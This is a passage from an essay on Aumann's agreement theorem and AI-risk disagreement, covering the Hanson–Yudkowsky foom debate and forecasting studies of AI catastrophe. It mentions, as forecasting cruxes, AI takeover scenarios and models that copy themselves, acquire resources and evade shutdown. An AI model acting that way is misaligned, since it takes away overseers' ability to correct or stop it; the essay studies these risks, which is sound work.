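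The theorem remains relevant despite human limitations. As one commenter on a LessWrong post about the theorem pointed out, a person about to agree to disagree can change his mind about the topic, or about whether both people are rational enough for the proof to apply. He can't consistently keep disagreeing while believing that every condition of the theorem holds.

### Knowing what the other person could have learned

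Wei Dai wrote the post at Finney's suggestion to explain the mathematics, and came away less impressed by its practical value. In *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*, Dai (2009) considers it unrealistic to assume that people know each other's information structure. The listener must know the speaker's partition exactly, and the speaker must know that the listener knows it in order to interpret the listener's reply.

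In the nine-state example, a single mistake about Alice's information can make Bob certain of something false. As before, Alice's cell is {1,2,3}, Bob's is {1,2,3,4}, and H, which is {3,4}, is false. Suppose Bob wrongly believes that Alice's information divides the states into {1,2,9} and {3,4,5,6,7,8}. When she announces a probability of 1/3 for H, he concludes that her cell is the larger one, because two of its six states belong to H. His own information then leaves only states 3 and 4, so he becomes certain of H, even though he trusted an honest person and made no arithmetic error.

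People could avoid this by telling each other what they have seen, as Dai recommends. But it is obvious without Aumann's theorem that people with a common prior will agree once they share all their information. Dai also points out that honest truth-seekers with a common prior may still disagree because they have too much information to exchange in practice.

One reader responded by citing Aaronson's bound on the number of messages needed to reach approximate agreement. That bound does not cover the computation involved, and another participant observed that most people cannot multiply three-digit numbers in their heads. A better reply was that two people who cannot work out what their combined information implies should say they are unsure what to believe. They may have to act on different guesses, but neither has good reason to think their own guess is better.

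This reply preserves part of the norm. That part applies most strongly to extreme credences such as "effectively zero" or 99%, which leave almost no room for the possibility that the other side has evidence one has failed to process. It doesn't require anyone to move to 50%, because a person can be unsure about a claim and still have good reason to think it unlikely.

### Agreement that nobody notices

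*Aumann-agreement is common* (2023), another LessWrong post, argues that people often behave as the theorem describes. Its author gives an example from a holiday in Norway. Before he looked up the ferry times, he and the ferry company assigned different probabilities to a departure at any given hour, which is a disagreement in Aumann's sense. He resolved it by reading the company's timetable and believing it. People settle many differences this way every day without thinking of them as disagreements. They use the word only for differences that last, mostly between people who do not trust each other.

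Trust produces agreement quickly, but the agreement can still be wrong. On the same trip, a railway company kept promising a train to Bergen after a storm had damaged the track. The author believed the company until someone else told him about the flooding.

The post also points out that pooling evidence can take two people further from their prior than either had gone alone. Suppose two researchers share a prior of 10% for some claim, or odds of 1:9. One finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, which brings her to 31%. The other finds separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, which brings him to 25%. If the two pieces of evidence are independent both if the claim is true and if it is false, combining them gives odds of 12:9, and both researchers should move to about 57%.

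A commenter on the post correctly objected that in most of its examples, information travels in one direction and nothing becomes common knowledge. Believing someone about a timetable takes only ordinary trust, which is much less than Aumann's theorem requires. The point about selection still holds, because it depends only on ordinary trust settling most differences at once. The public dispute over AI catastrophe is among the differences that remain, so it is not surprising that stating one's credence has not ended it.

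The same writer had met a rationalist who hoped to use the theorem to reduce disagreements about AI safety. The writer suspected that one cannot simply apply it that way, and asked LessWrong readers for examples to find out why. Two people answered. One thought that researchers can run enough quick experiments to understand the inner workings of neural networks, which critics consider too complex for humans. The other considered a rogue AI less pressing than the damage that AI tools are already doing to people's ability to coordinate. Neither explained why the other side remained unconvinced, and two answers are too few to test the idea.

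### Disagreement as a sign of conflict

According to a January 2026 argument on LessWrong, lasting disagreement is disguised conflict. If two people are waiting for a bus and only one has seen the schedule, the other adopts her estimate at once, since neither cares which of them was right. When people predictably defend their positions, at least one is acting as if he has a goal other than the truth. He need not be lying or even know about the goal, because an unnoticed bias has the same effect.

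On this view, goodwill can make both people in a dispute less accurate. Two people might look at a series of gray objects, with one mistaking 20% of them for green and the other mistaking 20% for red. If each tries to see things the other's way, they may agree that 20% are green and 20% are red, which is further from the truth than where either began. They would do better to keep arguing and check the objects against a color chart.

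The example is a good reason not to treat agreement as a success in itself. The inference from predictable disagreement to hidden motives is much weaker, because it assumes a common prior. As Cowen and Hanson explain, people with different priors know about the difference and expect to disagree because of it. An onlooker could then predict that the more worried person would stay more worried, even if both cared only about the truth. Hanson's 2001 advice to treat a predictable disagreement as a bias also assumes a common prior. People may also keep disagreeing because a full explanation would take too long, some of their evidence is secret, or one of them wrongly suspects the other of bias.

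### From a demand to a diagnostic

In its strong form, the norm requires people who know that they disagree to reach agreement or admit that at least one of them is at fault. This demand fails because rational people may have different priors. Cowen and Hanson's argument can restore it only where the priors differ because each person trusts himself more than he has reason to, and someone would have to show this for each dispute. Dai's objection defeats the strong norm even for people with a common prior, though they still have a reason to keep exchanging information.

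The other critiques leave the theorem useful as a diagnostic, because people who disagree can look for the condition that has failed. Finding it does not always mean finding someone to blame:

| Condition that fails | Is someone at fault? |
|---|---|
| Same event | No, they are answering different questions |
| Common prior | Disputed, unless a prior merely favors its owner |
| Bayesian updating | Someone has made an error, perhaps an unavoidable one |
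| Known information structure | No, people rarely know what others could have learned |
| Sincere reports | Yes if someone misreports, but a sincere person may also meet with unfounded distrust |
| Common knowledge of the posteriors | No, the exchange may be unfinished |

Several of the theorem's conditions can fail at once, and readers can seldom tell which ones from two published credences. To find out, people have to explain their reasons at length to someone who understands them and still disagrees. Hanson and Yudkowsky, who both knew the theorem well, did this in 2008 when they debated how suddenly AI would advance.

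## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on sudden AI takeoff

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about sudden AI takeoff through the second half of 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared. Both accepted the theory of disagreement and each thought the other honest and clever, so a norm of agreement should have worked for them if it works for anyone. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and comments, the transcript of their 2011 in-person debate, and some later summaries. By the end of the book, they were no closer to agreeing on the main question.

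That question was whether to expect a foom, a fast and local rise in one AI system's capability through self-improvement. A foom could end well if the AI had good values, and AI could cause a catastrophe without one. But a foom would leave people almost no time to correct a mistake, so anyone who expects one has much more reason to expect a catastrophe.

In November 2008 Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should be working out how to make it friendly. Their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. In his printed reply, Yudkowsky did not dispute that figure. He corrected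 only the credit for the idea, which he gave to the mathematician I. J. Good.

### Insights, content and leaks

Hanson began with Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, which would help them build still better ones. By 1968 his team could show the public a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought that if any small group could have used such a loop to get far ahead of the rest of the world, it was this one. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky answered that the outcome depends on how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own abilities. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over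 and Engelbart had not.

Hanson and Yudkowsky came to describe their dispute in terms of architecture and content. Roughly, a mind's architecture is how it learns and reasons, and its content is what it has learned. If AI systems improve mostly by gaining content, and developers share standards, the whole industry might grow very fast without any one project getting far ahead. If architecture matters most, a team that finds a powerful insight could build an AI that finds the next one sooner than everyone else combined.

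Hanson calculated that twenty insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, which he called nowhere near enough for a takeover. A few days later he estimated that an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude (factors of ten) to take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that he expected a different course. Some years of work would bring an AI to a critical point, two to six orders of magnitude of improvement would then give it advanced nanotechnology, and more growth would follow. A factor of a million is six orders of magnitude, so if both men were measuring the same thing, Hanson's twenty insights would have covered the stretch from the critical point to nanotechnology, which Yudkowsky cared about most. Hanson was measuring something like economic output, but Yudkowsky didn't specify his measure.

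Yudkowsky's main evidence that architecture matters was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. A human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees cannot do what one human does. The brain also evolved without foresight, from neurons that run at less than a millionth the speed of transistors, so he thought intelligence could go far beyond the human level. Hanson thought humans had surpassed chimpanzees because language let them accumulate culture, which requires no great improvement in the brain's design. He also objected that people can see a flaw without knowing how to fix it, just as someone can tell that a car's bumper is too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

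A large insight gives one team an advantage over the others only if they can't obtain it. Hanson pointed out that companies try to keep secrets and mostly fail. Yudkowsky replied that the US National Security Agency succeeds, and that AI projects in 2008 had such different designs that they could hardly use one another's work.

### Growth transitions and "reference class tennis"

Hanson based his expectations on economic history. *A note on historical economic growth* quotes his 2000 paper, which treats that history as a series of steady growth rates with rare jumps between them, and concludes that another dramatic jump could come within a century. In 2008 he counted four earlier jumps: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans 2 million years ago, farming 10,000 years ago and industry 200 years ago. He expected the economy to double every week to month after the next one, but doubted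 that one project would capture this growth.

Hanson based that doubt on who had gained from the last three transitions. Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely. When farming spread, he estimated, about half of the change came from farmers taking over territory and half from their neighbors copying and intermarrying with them. Edinburgh gained from industry but did not take over the world. Hanson explained this trend toward less displacement by saying that information had come to leak more easily. He later said that the transitions give a "useful, if weak, data-driven prior" for how AI will develop.

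Three past transitions without a takeover by a single small group are too little evidence to have produced Hanson's estimate of less than 1%. Suppose the chance of such a takeover at each transition is like the unknown bias of the coin in Aumann's example, with every value equally likely at first. After three transitions without a takeover, the chance of one at the next is (0 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 20%. To get from 20% to less than 1%, Hanson would have needed to give hand-coded AI less than a 5% chance of causing the next transition. He thought computer emulations of human brains would probably arrive first, but he called his disagreement with Yudkowsky about this modest. Most of his confidence must have come from elsewhere, chiefly from economists' finding that innovation consists mostly of many small gains.

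Hanson did not rely heavily on the pattern either. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if it broke, Hanson put the probability of that happening at between a quarter and a half. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Phase transitions and AGI* makes the related point that so few transitions provide very little evidence about when the next one is due, so other evidence could easily outweigh them.

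Yudkowsky objected to extending any trend past a change in its causes. Moore's law, the steady growth in what computer chips can do, depends on engineers who think at human speed. If minds a million times faster took over the engineering, he saw no reason for the old curve to continue. He preferred to reason about the causes directly, even if that gave only loose conclusions such as "things should speed up here". He considered the origin of life and the arrival of human intelligence the past events most like a foom. Hanson agreed that the winner took nearly everything in both, and had himself written that our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of its competitors.

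Hanson and Yudkowsky accepted much the same history but disagreed about which parts of it resemble AI. In 2012 Yudkowsky complained that arguments over analogies turn into "reference class tennis", because the possible analogies are unlimited and everyone has a favorite. Hanson replied in 2013 that he did not believe in one true analogy. He wanted to use categories that a community of researchers had already tested on related problems, which for growth meant categories from economics.

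This answer is reasonable, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Growth economists have tested their categories on economies run by humans, while Yudkowsky's case rests on what happens when the minds change. His complaint also applies to his own argument, which relies on two events, one of them billions of years old, and is not obviously more reliable than an argument from three.

### The search for the real source

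By December, Hanson and Yudkowsky both wanted to know why they still disagreed. In "True Sources of Disagreement", Yudkowsky wrote that he had always expected the hard part would be exposing the real reasons for each person's beliefs, and that nobody can do this for someone else. He had worn himself out on a walk, asking himself how much of the AI problem comes down to large insights, how much is unavoidable detail, and why he thought so.

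Yudkowsky's best guess was that Hanson treated minds as black boxes. Hanson's future contained many agents much like humans, only cheaper. Yudkowsky wanted to look inside the box and ask what happens when someone enlarges, speeds up or redesigns the brain. Hanson answered that every economic model leaves things out, and that his could already represent better minds as better products. He thought the open question was how easy such products are to improve.

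Yudkowsky then tested the reason Hanson had given for rejecting his arguments, which was that they used "unvetted" concepts. He compared two growth models, one by each of them. In his own, *y* is computing power and *t* is time, and human researchers make computers improve exponentially, so that *y* = e^*t*. If the researchers themselves run on the computers, they speed up as the computers do. Yudkowsky wrote this as:

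dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

Computing power then becomes infinite at the finite time C. The same happens in a more literal version, dy/dt = y², in which researchers who think *y* times as fast make *y* times as much progress per year. Its solution is y = 1/(C − t). Yudkowsky did not expect growth to continue without limit, but he argued that experience supported his model at least as well as it supported Hanson's, which also described a world nobody had seen. So he asked whether Hanson was really bothered by the lack of vetting or disliked the conclusions.

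Hanson objected more specifically that such mathematics leaves out diminishing returns. If each doubling of computing power also makes the next improvement twice as hard to find, the literal version becomes dy/dt = y²/y = y, which is ordinary exponential growth. A foom can happen only if the feedback is stronger than everything that slows it down, and neither man could measure the feedback's strength.

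Hanson and Yudkowsky tried to find a referee. Hanson said that most readers of the blog could not judge between their models but growth specialists could, and he suggested his colleague Garrett Jones. Yudkowsky asked whether Jones had already discussed the issue with Hanson, because the opinion of someone who had heard one side for years would not be independent evidence. He said he avoided citing an AI researcher who agreed with him for the same reason. Hanson answered that Jones had read and liked his growth paper but had never talked with him about Yudkowsky's ideas. Yudkowsky agreed to a reply from Jones by email, and the printed exchange ends there. Asking Jones was probably the best step either of them took, since it would have brought in evidence that neither could dismiss as the other's bias.

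After months of debate, they also still had trouble describing each other's views. The day after "True Sources", Hanson contrasted his own picture of slow, competitive change with what he took to be Yudkowsky's, in which a team of geniuses builds "a God to rule us all". Yudkowsky replied that this didn't represent his views "even poorly". He then listed his positions without defending them, because he thought they had to establish what he believed before they could discuss why he believed it.

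### The coin example

On 10 December Yudkowsky turned to the theory itself in "The Mechanics of Disagreement". He argues that if a person trusts another mind to process evidence correctly, that mind's beliefs are also evidence. In his example, two unnamed reasoners, here called Alice and Bob, estimate the probability that a fair coin has landed heads. Alice has evidence for heads with a likelihood ratio of 4:1, so she announces 80%. Bob, who has separate evidence, hears her estimate and answers 25%, or odds of 1:3.

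If Bob counted Alice's evidence at the full 4:1, his own evidence must be 1:12, because 4:1 times 1:12 is 4:12, or 1:3. Alice should then accept his 25%. But Bob may trust her less than she trusts herself. Perhaps her arguments seemed worth 40:1 to her, and she cut this to 4:1 to allow for her own irrationality, while Bob thinks she should have cut it to 2:1. His own evidence is then only 1:6. If Alice knows this, and is right that he discounts her arguments too much, she should combine her 4:1 with his 1:6 to get 4:6, or 40%.

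The figure printed in the post is 57%, which is a mistake. Yudkowsky's working beside it multiplies 2:1 by 1:6 to get 2:6, and that is 25%, the credence Alice should have if Bob's discount is correct. The answer would be 57% only if Bob had given her evidence no weight at all:

| How Bob counts Alice's evidence | Bob's own evidence | Alice's credence if Bob is right about her | Alice's credence if her 4:1 was right |
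|---|---|---|---|
| 4:1 | 1:12 | 25% | 25% |
| 2:1 | 1:6 | 25% | 40% |
| 1:1 (no weight) | 1:3 | 25% | 57% |

With the correct numbers, the example shows how two people can still disagree after they have worked out each other's evidence. Alice's odds of 4:6 are twice Bob's 2:6, the same factor by which they disagree about her reliability. If Alice also discounted Bob's evidence, the two factors would multiply.

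Credences of 10% and 1% in a sudden AI takeoff differ by a factor of eleven in odds. If Hanson and Yudkowsky each thought the other overrated his own evidence by a factor of about 3.3, that would account for the whole gap, since 3.3 times 3.3 is about 11. Neither would have to think the other dishonest or foolish. This assumes that each could tell what evidence the other had, but their trouble describing each other's views suggests that they couldn't.

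Yudkowsky said people should change their beliefs to make them more accurate, and he warned against treating a change as a concession that the other side ought to match. He also doubted that two real people could settle which of them trusts himself too much, because that argument soon "trails off into psychoanalysis and noise".

Yudkowsky listed three reasons a person might give for continuing to disagree with someone: the other person's arguments are clearly flawed, the other person is clearly ignoring their arguments, or the other person is clearly too sure of himself. He noted that creationists say all of these things about scientists. He included "clearly" because a person should be wary of relying on a fault that outsiders can't see.

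Hanson replied in a short comment that if Bob believed Alice would disagree with him only when he clearly had one of these faults, he would take her continued disagreement as a sign that he had one, and back down. Alice can therefore keep using these excuses only against someone who doesn't believe she uses them properly. Bob can say the same about Alice, so an onlooker cannot use the list to decide which of them should give way. Both men had made such complaints that month. Yudkowsky suspected that Hanson had not finished reading his posts on friendly AI. Hanson remarked that Yudkowsky's scenario was flattering to would-be Einsteins, and asked why Yudkowsky couldn't share his revolutionary clues, if he had any.

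### The debate at Jane Street

The two met again in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, to debate whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate more of the world than the first farmers or industrialists had. Yudkowsky told the audience about Aumann's theorem and said that, since he and Hanson both knew it, their failure to agree was "really quite embarrassing".

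Much of the argument was familiar. Yudkowsky compared intelligence to a car, whose design someone can improve, while Hanson compared it to New York, which is better than other cities because of thousands of small things. A man in the audience then asked whether a foom was more likely to be local if machines went quickly from a tenth of human ability to ten times human ability. Both speakers agreed that it was, as long as every other speed stayed the same. A crux of their disagreement was therefore how fast an AI improves itself compared with how fast its advances reach everyone else.

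The audience voted before and after the debate. Yudkowsky's side led 45 to 40 at the start and trailed 32 to 33 at the end, so 20 fewer people took a side. "Good. You should be undecided," Hanson said. When he later claimed the win, he put it in quotation marks because he thought contrarians usually gain votes in such debates. The moderator called the count highly unscientific, and it recorded sides rather than credences. Becoming undecided is a sensible response to hearing two well-informed people contradict each other, but neither speaker responded to the other that way.

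In his closing statement, Hanson said, "I respect Eliezer greatly," and added that he was glad Yudkowsky was the one working on the problem. He agreed that a sudden takeoff was possible and that somebody should prepare for it, but he worried that such an exciting scenario would draw attention away from more likely ones.

### How their predictions have held up

The world has since supplied evidence that neither man had in 2008. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a LessWrong post from 2023, goes through the book for predictions that time had tested. Five were fairly easy to score:

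| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which will come first, AI or brain emulations? | AI | Emulations, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Can different AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, once designs converge | Hanson |
| Do improvements in one AI project help the others? | Little | A great deal | Hanson |
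| What matters more for progress? | Algorithms | Computing power and content | Hanson |

The post's author gives Hanson a slight lead overall, mainly because he considers computing power more important than Cyc. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind as capable as a human's. But researchers made progress by running neural networks on far more hardware, and the computing power they used doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020.

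The score of three to two overstates Hanson's lead, because the two questions about sharing are nearly the same. Counting them as one ties the score at two each. But sharing bears directly on whether a foom would be local, and Cyc has little to do with that. The evidence up to 2023 therefore counts against the version of foom in which a small team in a basement overtakes the world with a design nobody else can use. It bears less on a foom inside a large company that has plenty of hardware and keeps its methods secret.

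Yudkowsky interprets the same years differently. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games. He took this as a sign that accumulated human knowledge is no barrier to a fast-learning machine. Hanson considered it very weak evidence, since he had always allowed that narrow tools could progress quickly without such knowledge. Language models are evidence for Hanson on this point, because companies train them on a large share of everything people have written. Yudkowsky also claims that GPT-3, a language model, should not have existed on Hanson's view, because its simple design works across many subjects. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that a search of the book found no clear prediction of this from Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky has also said that AI projects need so much computing power because of the researchers' limits, not because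 of anything basic about computer science.

One reviewer of the post compared predictions like these to astrology because people still disagree about whether they came true. The comparison is too harsh on the forecast about emulations, but it fits the dispute over human knowledge. Hanson and Yudkowsky seldom settled in advance how likely such results would be under each view.

The post's author first wrote that Hanson puts the chance of AI doom below 1% and Yudkowsky puts it above 99%. He qualified this because commenters pointed out that the two seem to mean different things by "doom". Hanson can accept a future in which our descendants' values drift far from ours, while Yudkowsky in 2008 called such a future empty of value. Some of the gap between their estimates may therefore come from how they classify the same outcome, but most of it cannot, since Yudkowsky now expects superhuman AI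 built with present methods to kill everyone.

The crux from the Jane Street debate suggests looking now at how much AI research AI systems do themselves and how long a laboratory that gets ahead stays ahead. Suppose a laboratory has a three-month lead and its AI makes research ten times as fast. It would make thirty months of ordinary progress before its rivals had the same help. If that much progress would make it unbeatable, a short lead is enough for a foom. If not, the rivals get the same speedup and keep competing.

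Each man could fit either trend into his view. If AI takes over more of the research while leads stay short, Hanson can say that the industry is speeding up together, as he expected. Yudkowsky can reply that he always allowed for some years of ordinary progress before the critical point, and that short leads before it show little about what happens afterwards. The trends are harder to interpret because the leading companies now publish less, which gives their ideas fewer ways to leak but also hides how far ahead anyone is.

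### What kept them apart

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky accused the other of misreporting his views, and Hanson's praise in 2011 came after years of argument, so distrust of each other's honesty does not explain their disagreement. They had less trust in each other's judgment, and the coin example shows that even moderate doubts about judgment can sustain a tenfold gap.

They also ran out of energy. Hanson started to wrap up in December 2008 because the discussion had taken more time than he could spare, and a day later Yudkowsky wrote that he felt "burned" too. By then they had not cleared up basic misunderstandings, such as how much growth a foom requires. Hanson said that he did not yet understand the argument from chimpanzees, which was one of Yudkowsky's main arguments. More effort would surely have helped. When Yudkowsky explained that a foom might take two years, Hanson immediately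 replied that the world might then have a year to destroy the AI, which gave them a new and more specific question to discuss.

Hanson and Yudkowsky probably kept disagreeing mainly because they had different priors. They agreed about the history of life, farming and industry but disagreed about how strongly each part of it bears on AI, which in Aumann's framework points to different priors. They still disagreed after returning to the argument in 2011 and 2013, and after a decade of new evidence. Yudkowsky's picture of how minds work may have contained real information that he never managed to put into words. If so, some of the apparent difference in priors was a failure to communicate.

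Their records can't settle this, because the theory of agreement requires people to exchange revised probabilities. Hanson gave a probability for each man in November 2008, and they exchanged hundreds of pages of arguments over the following years, but neither announced a revised probability for the original question.

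## Experiments in which experts and forecasters tried to agree

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people make predictions, has twice brought together people who disagree about AI catastrophe, had them argue, and then asked for their probabilities again. Hanson and Yudkowsky never gave their probabilities again after their debate. In both studies, the less worried participants were mostly superforecasters, generalists selected for their past accuracy on short-run questions.

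### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), half of its 170 participants were superforecasters and half were subject specialists, mostly from universities, research laboratories and think tanks. They forecast 59 questions about long-run dangers to humanity, first alone and then in online groups of only superforecasters or only specialists. Later, each group of superforecasters merged with a group of specialists, debated again and submitted new forecasts.

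Organizers can't wait until 2100 to pay forecasters for accuracy, and they could never pay anyone for correctly predicting human extinction. They instead gave participants an incentive to share persuasive arguments, according to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the institute's report on its second study. That incentive rewards people for persuading others but not for updating their own views.

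The median forecasts for 2100 were far apart. A catastrophe here meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts put the odds of extinction from AI about eight times higher than the superforecasters did, and neither group persuaded the other much. Specialists also gave higher figures than superforecasters for other extinction risks, such as nuclear war, but the difference was largest for AI. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years, so different short-term expectations could not explain most of the gap.

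Critics thought the tournament was too shallow. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them. One participant had noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, although the institute says its experts included well-published AI researchers. The second study gave a smaller group much more time and covered only AI.

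### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023, with eleven skeptics and eleven people concerned about the risk. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists, all of whom had put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, had recommended or approved the members of the concerned group.

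This selection made agreement harder to reach, because the study began with people whom one round of debate had already failed to persuade. A superforecaster who had been persuaded during the tournament to raise their estimate to 2%, for example, could not have joined the skeptics. The gap between the groups is also no evidence of how far apart experts and superforecasters are in general.

The institute paid participants by the hour. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, and the two summarized each other's views and looked for the cruxes of their disagreement. Between calls, everyone debated on an online forum. The skeptics also read a series of essays on why AI might make this the most important century, and most of them attended three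 sessions with AI risk experts, including one from DeepMind.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Group | | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
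| | end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| | end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by about a fifth in percentage points. The concerned group's median odds were about 333 times the skeptics' at the start and about 208 times at the end. Even then, every concerned participant gave a higher probability than every skeptic.

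Little of this movement seems to have come from the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited how governments and the public were responding to AI in the weeks after GPT-4 came out, which was news available to both groups. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had moved some probability to an AI takeover that fell short of existential catastrophe, and one gave no reason. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

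The strict definition explains some of the gap, since a skeptic may expect AI to kill a great many people but leave survivors who rebuild. The institute therefore also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The medians were 1% and 32%, which reduces the ratio of the odds to about 47, still much larger than the tournament's.

Unfamiliarity with the other side's arguments explains less of the disagreement than the critics had supposed. In a closing survey, participants listed the best arguments for each side, and the lists mostly matched. Both groups included, for example, the arguments that killing everyone is hard and that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI keep to human goals. However, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the skeptics' account of the concerned group's views left out its argument that humanity survives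 only if many separate things go right.

Another commenter thought the result should worry the concerned. He wrote that an argument that fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records is probably too weak to overcome the usual presumption against long, complicated arguments about the future. But those records mostly cover geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone forecasts technological change well over many decades, which limits how much either side should defer to the other.

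Adversarial collaborations in general also often fail to persuade opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers classed as complicated.

### How much a crux is worth

The institute wanted to know what would bring the groups closer, so it asked them for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might change their minds about 2100. The groups and the organizers came up with about 250 ideas. The institute turned 33 of these into questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each, and had a few forecast more carefully, for about an hour each.

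For each possible crux C, participants estimated the probability of C and the probability of an existential catastrophe, X, if C happened. The probability of X if C did not happen then follows, because the two must average out to the person's present credence. The value of C is how much of the person's uncertainty about X its answer should remove. Uncertainty about a credence *p* is:

U(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

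This is zero when *p* is 0% or 100% and highest at 50%. The value of the crux is the present uncertainty minus the average uncertainty once the answer is known:

value = U(P(X)) − [P(C) × U(P(X | C)) + P(not C) × U(P(X | not C))]

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts X at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will raise her probability of X to 28%, and if not, she must lower it to 15.7%. With logarithms to base 10, her uncertainty is 0.2173 now and will average 0.2128 afterwards. Resolving this crux would therefore reduce her uncertainty by an average of 0.0045. That is about 2% of the reduction she would get from learning whether X will happen, even though the crux would shift her credence by several points either way.

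That is about as good as the concerned group's best questions. When participants could each pick their own most valuable question, the median value was about 5% of an oracle's value in the concerned group and 10% among the skeptics. Six questions were worth nothing to the median member of either group, who would have given the same forecast whatever the answer. They included whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year until 2030 and whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before release.

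A second measure shows how far a crux should narrow the gap between two people. The best question by this measure was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and evade deactivation "in the wild". The study illustrates this question's effect with two participants, a skeptic called Blake and a concerned participant called Yael (both aliases).

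| | Now | If evaluators find these abilities | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake's credence in X | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael's credence in X | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. The measure uses the geometric mean of their odds, which corresponds to a probability of 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by 22% and 78% gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, one point less than the present gap. The study measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale and reports a reduction of about 5%, which is close to the figure from simple subtraction. All of the expected narrowing comes from the case in which evaluators find nothing and Yael becomes less worried, since a positive finding would widen the gap.

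The institute was hoping for stronger cruxes. A single question can sometimes account for almost all of a large disagreement, as another invented example in the study shows. Alice puts extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI brings explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it doesn't. They differ only because Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%, so learning whether it happens would remove almost all of their disagreement. The institute suggests that such a question is unlikely to exist when people disagree a great deal, because if it did, they would already disagree less, but the example shows that this reasoning does not always hold.

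So a large gap can depend on one question, but only if the two people disagree about that question as sharply as they do about catastrophe. The real participants had several disagreements, including how soon AI will far surpass people and whether it will develop dangerous goals, so resolving any one of them could close only part of the gap. Someone with a very low credence must also think it unlikely that a crux will raise it much. A person at 0.1%, for example, cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to any event that would bring her up to 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for her whole 0.1%.

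These values depend on people predicting their own reactions correctly, which the participants may not have done. In the ten-minute version of one question, the median concerned participant said that two AI-caused disasters of increasing size would raise X to 37%. In the hour-long version, the median was 17%, below the group's starting median. Concerned participants also said that new AI policies would change their forecasts only a little, yet policy responses were the most common reason they gave for changing them. With 22 participants, the ranking of most questions could also have been due to chance.

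### Whose change of mind would count

For each group, the most valuable question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the skeptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the chance of AI extinction at 5% or more in 2030. If so, the median skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Nanda, would say that their estimates had halved. If so, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%.

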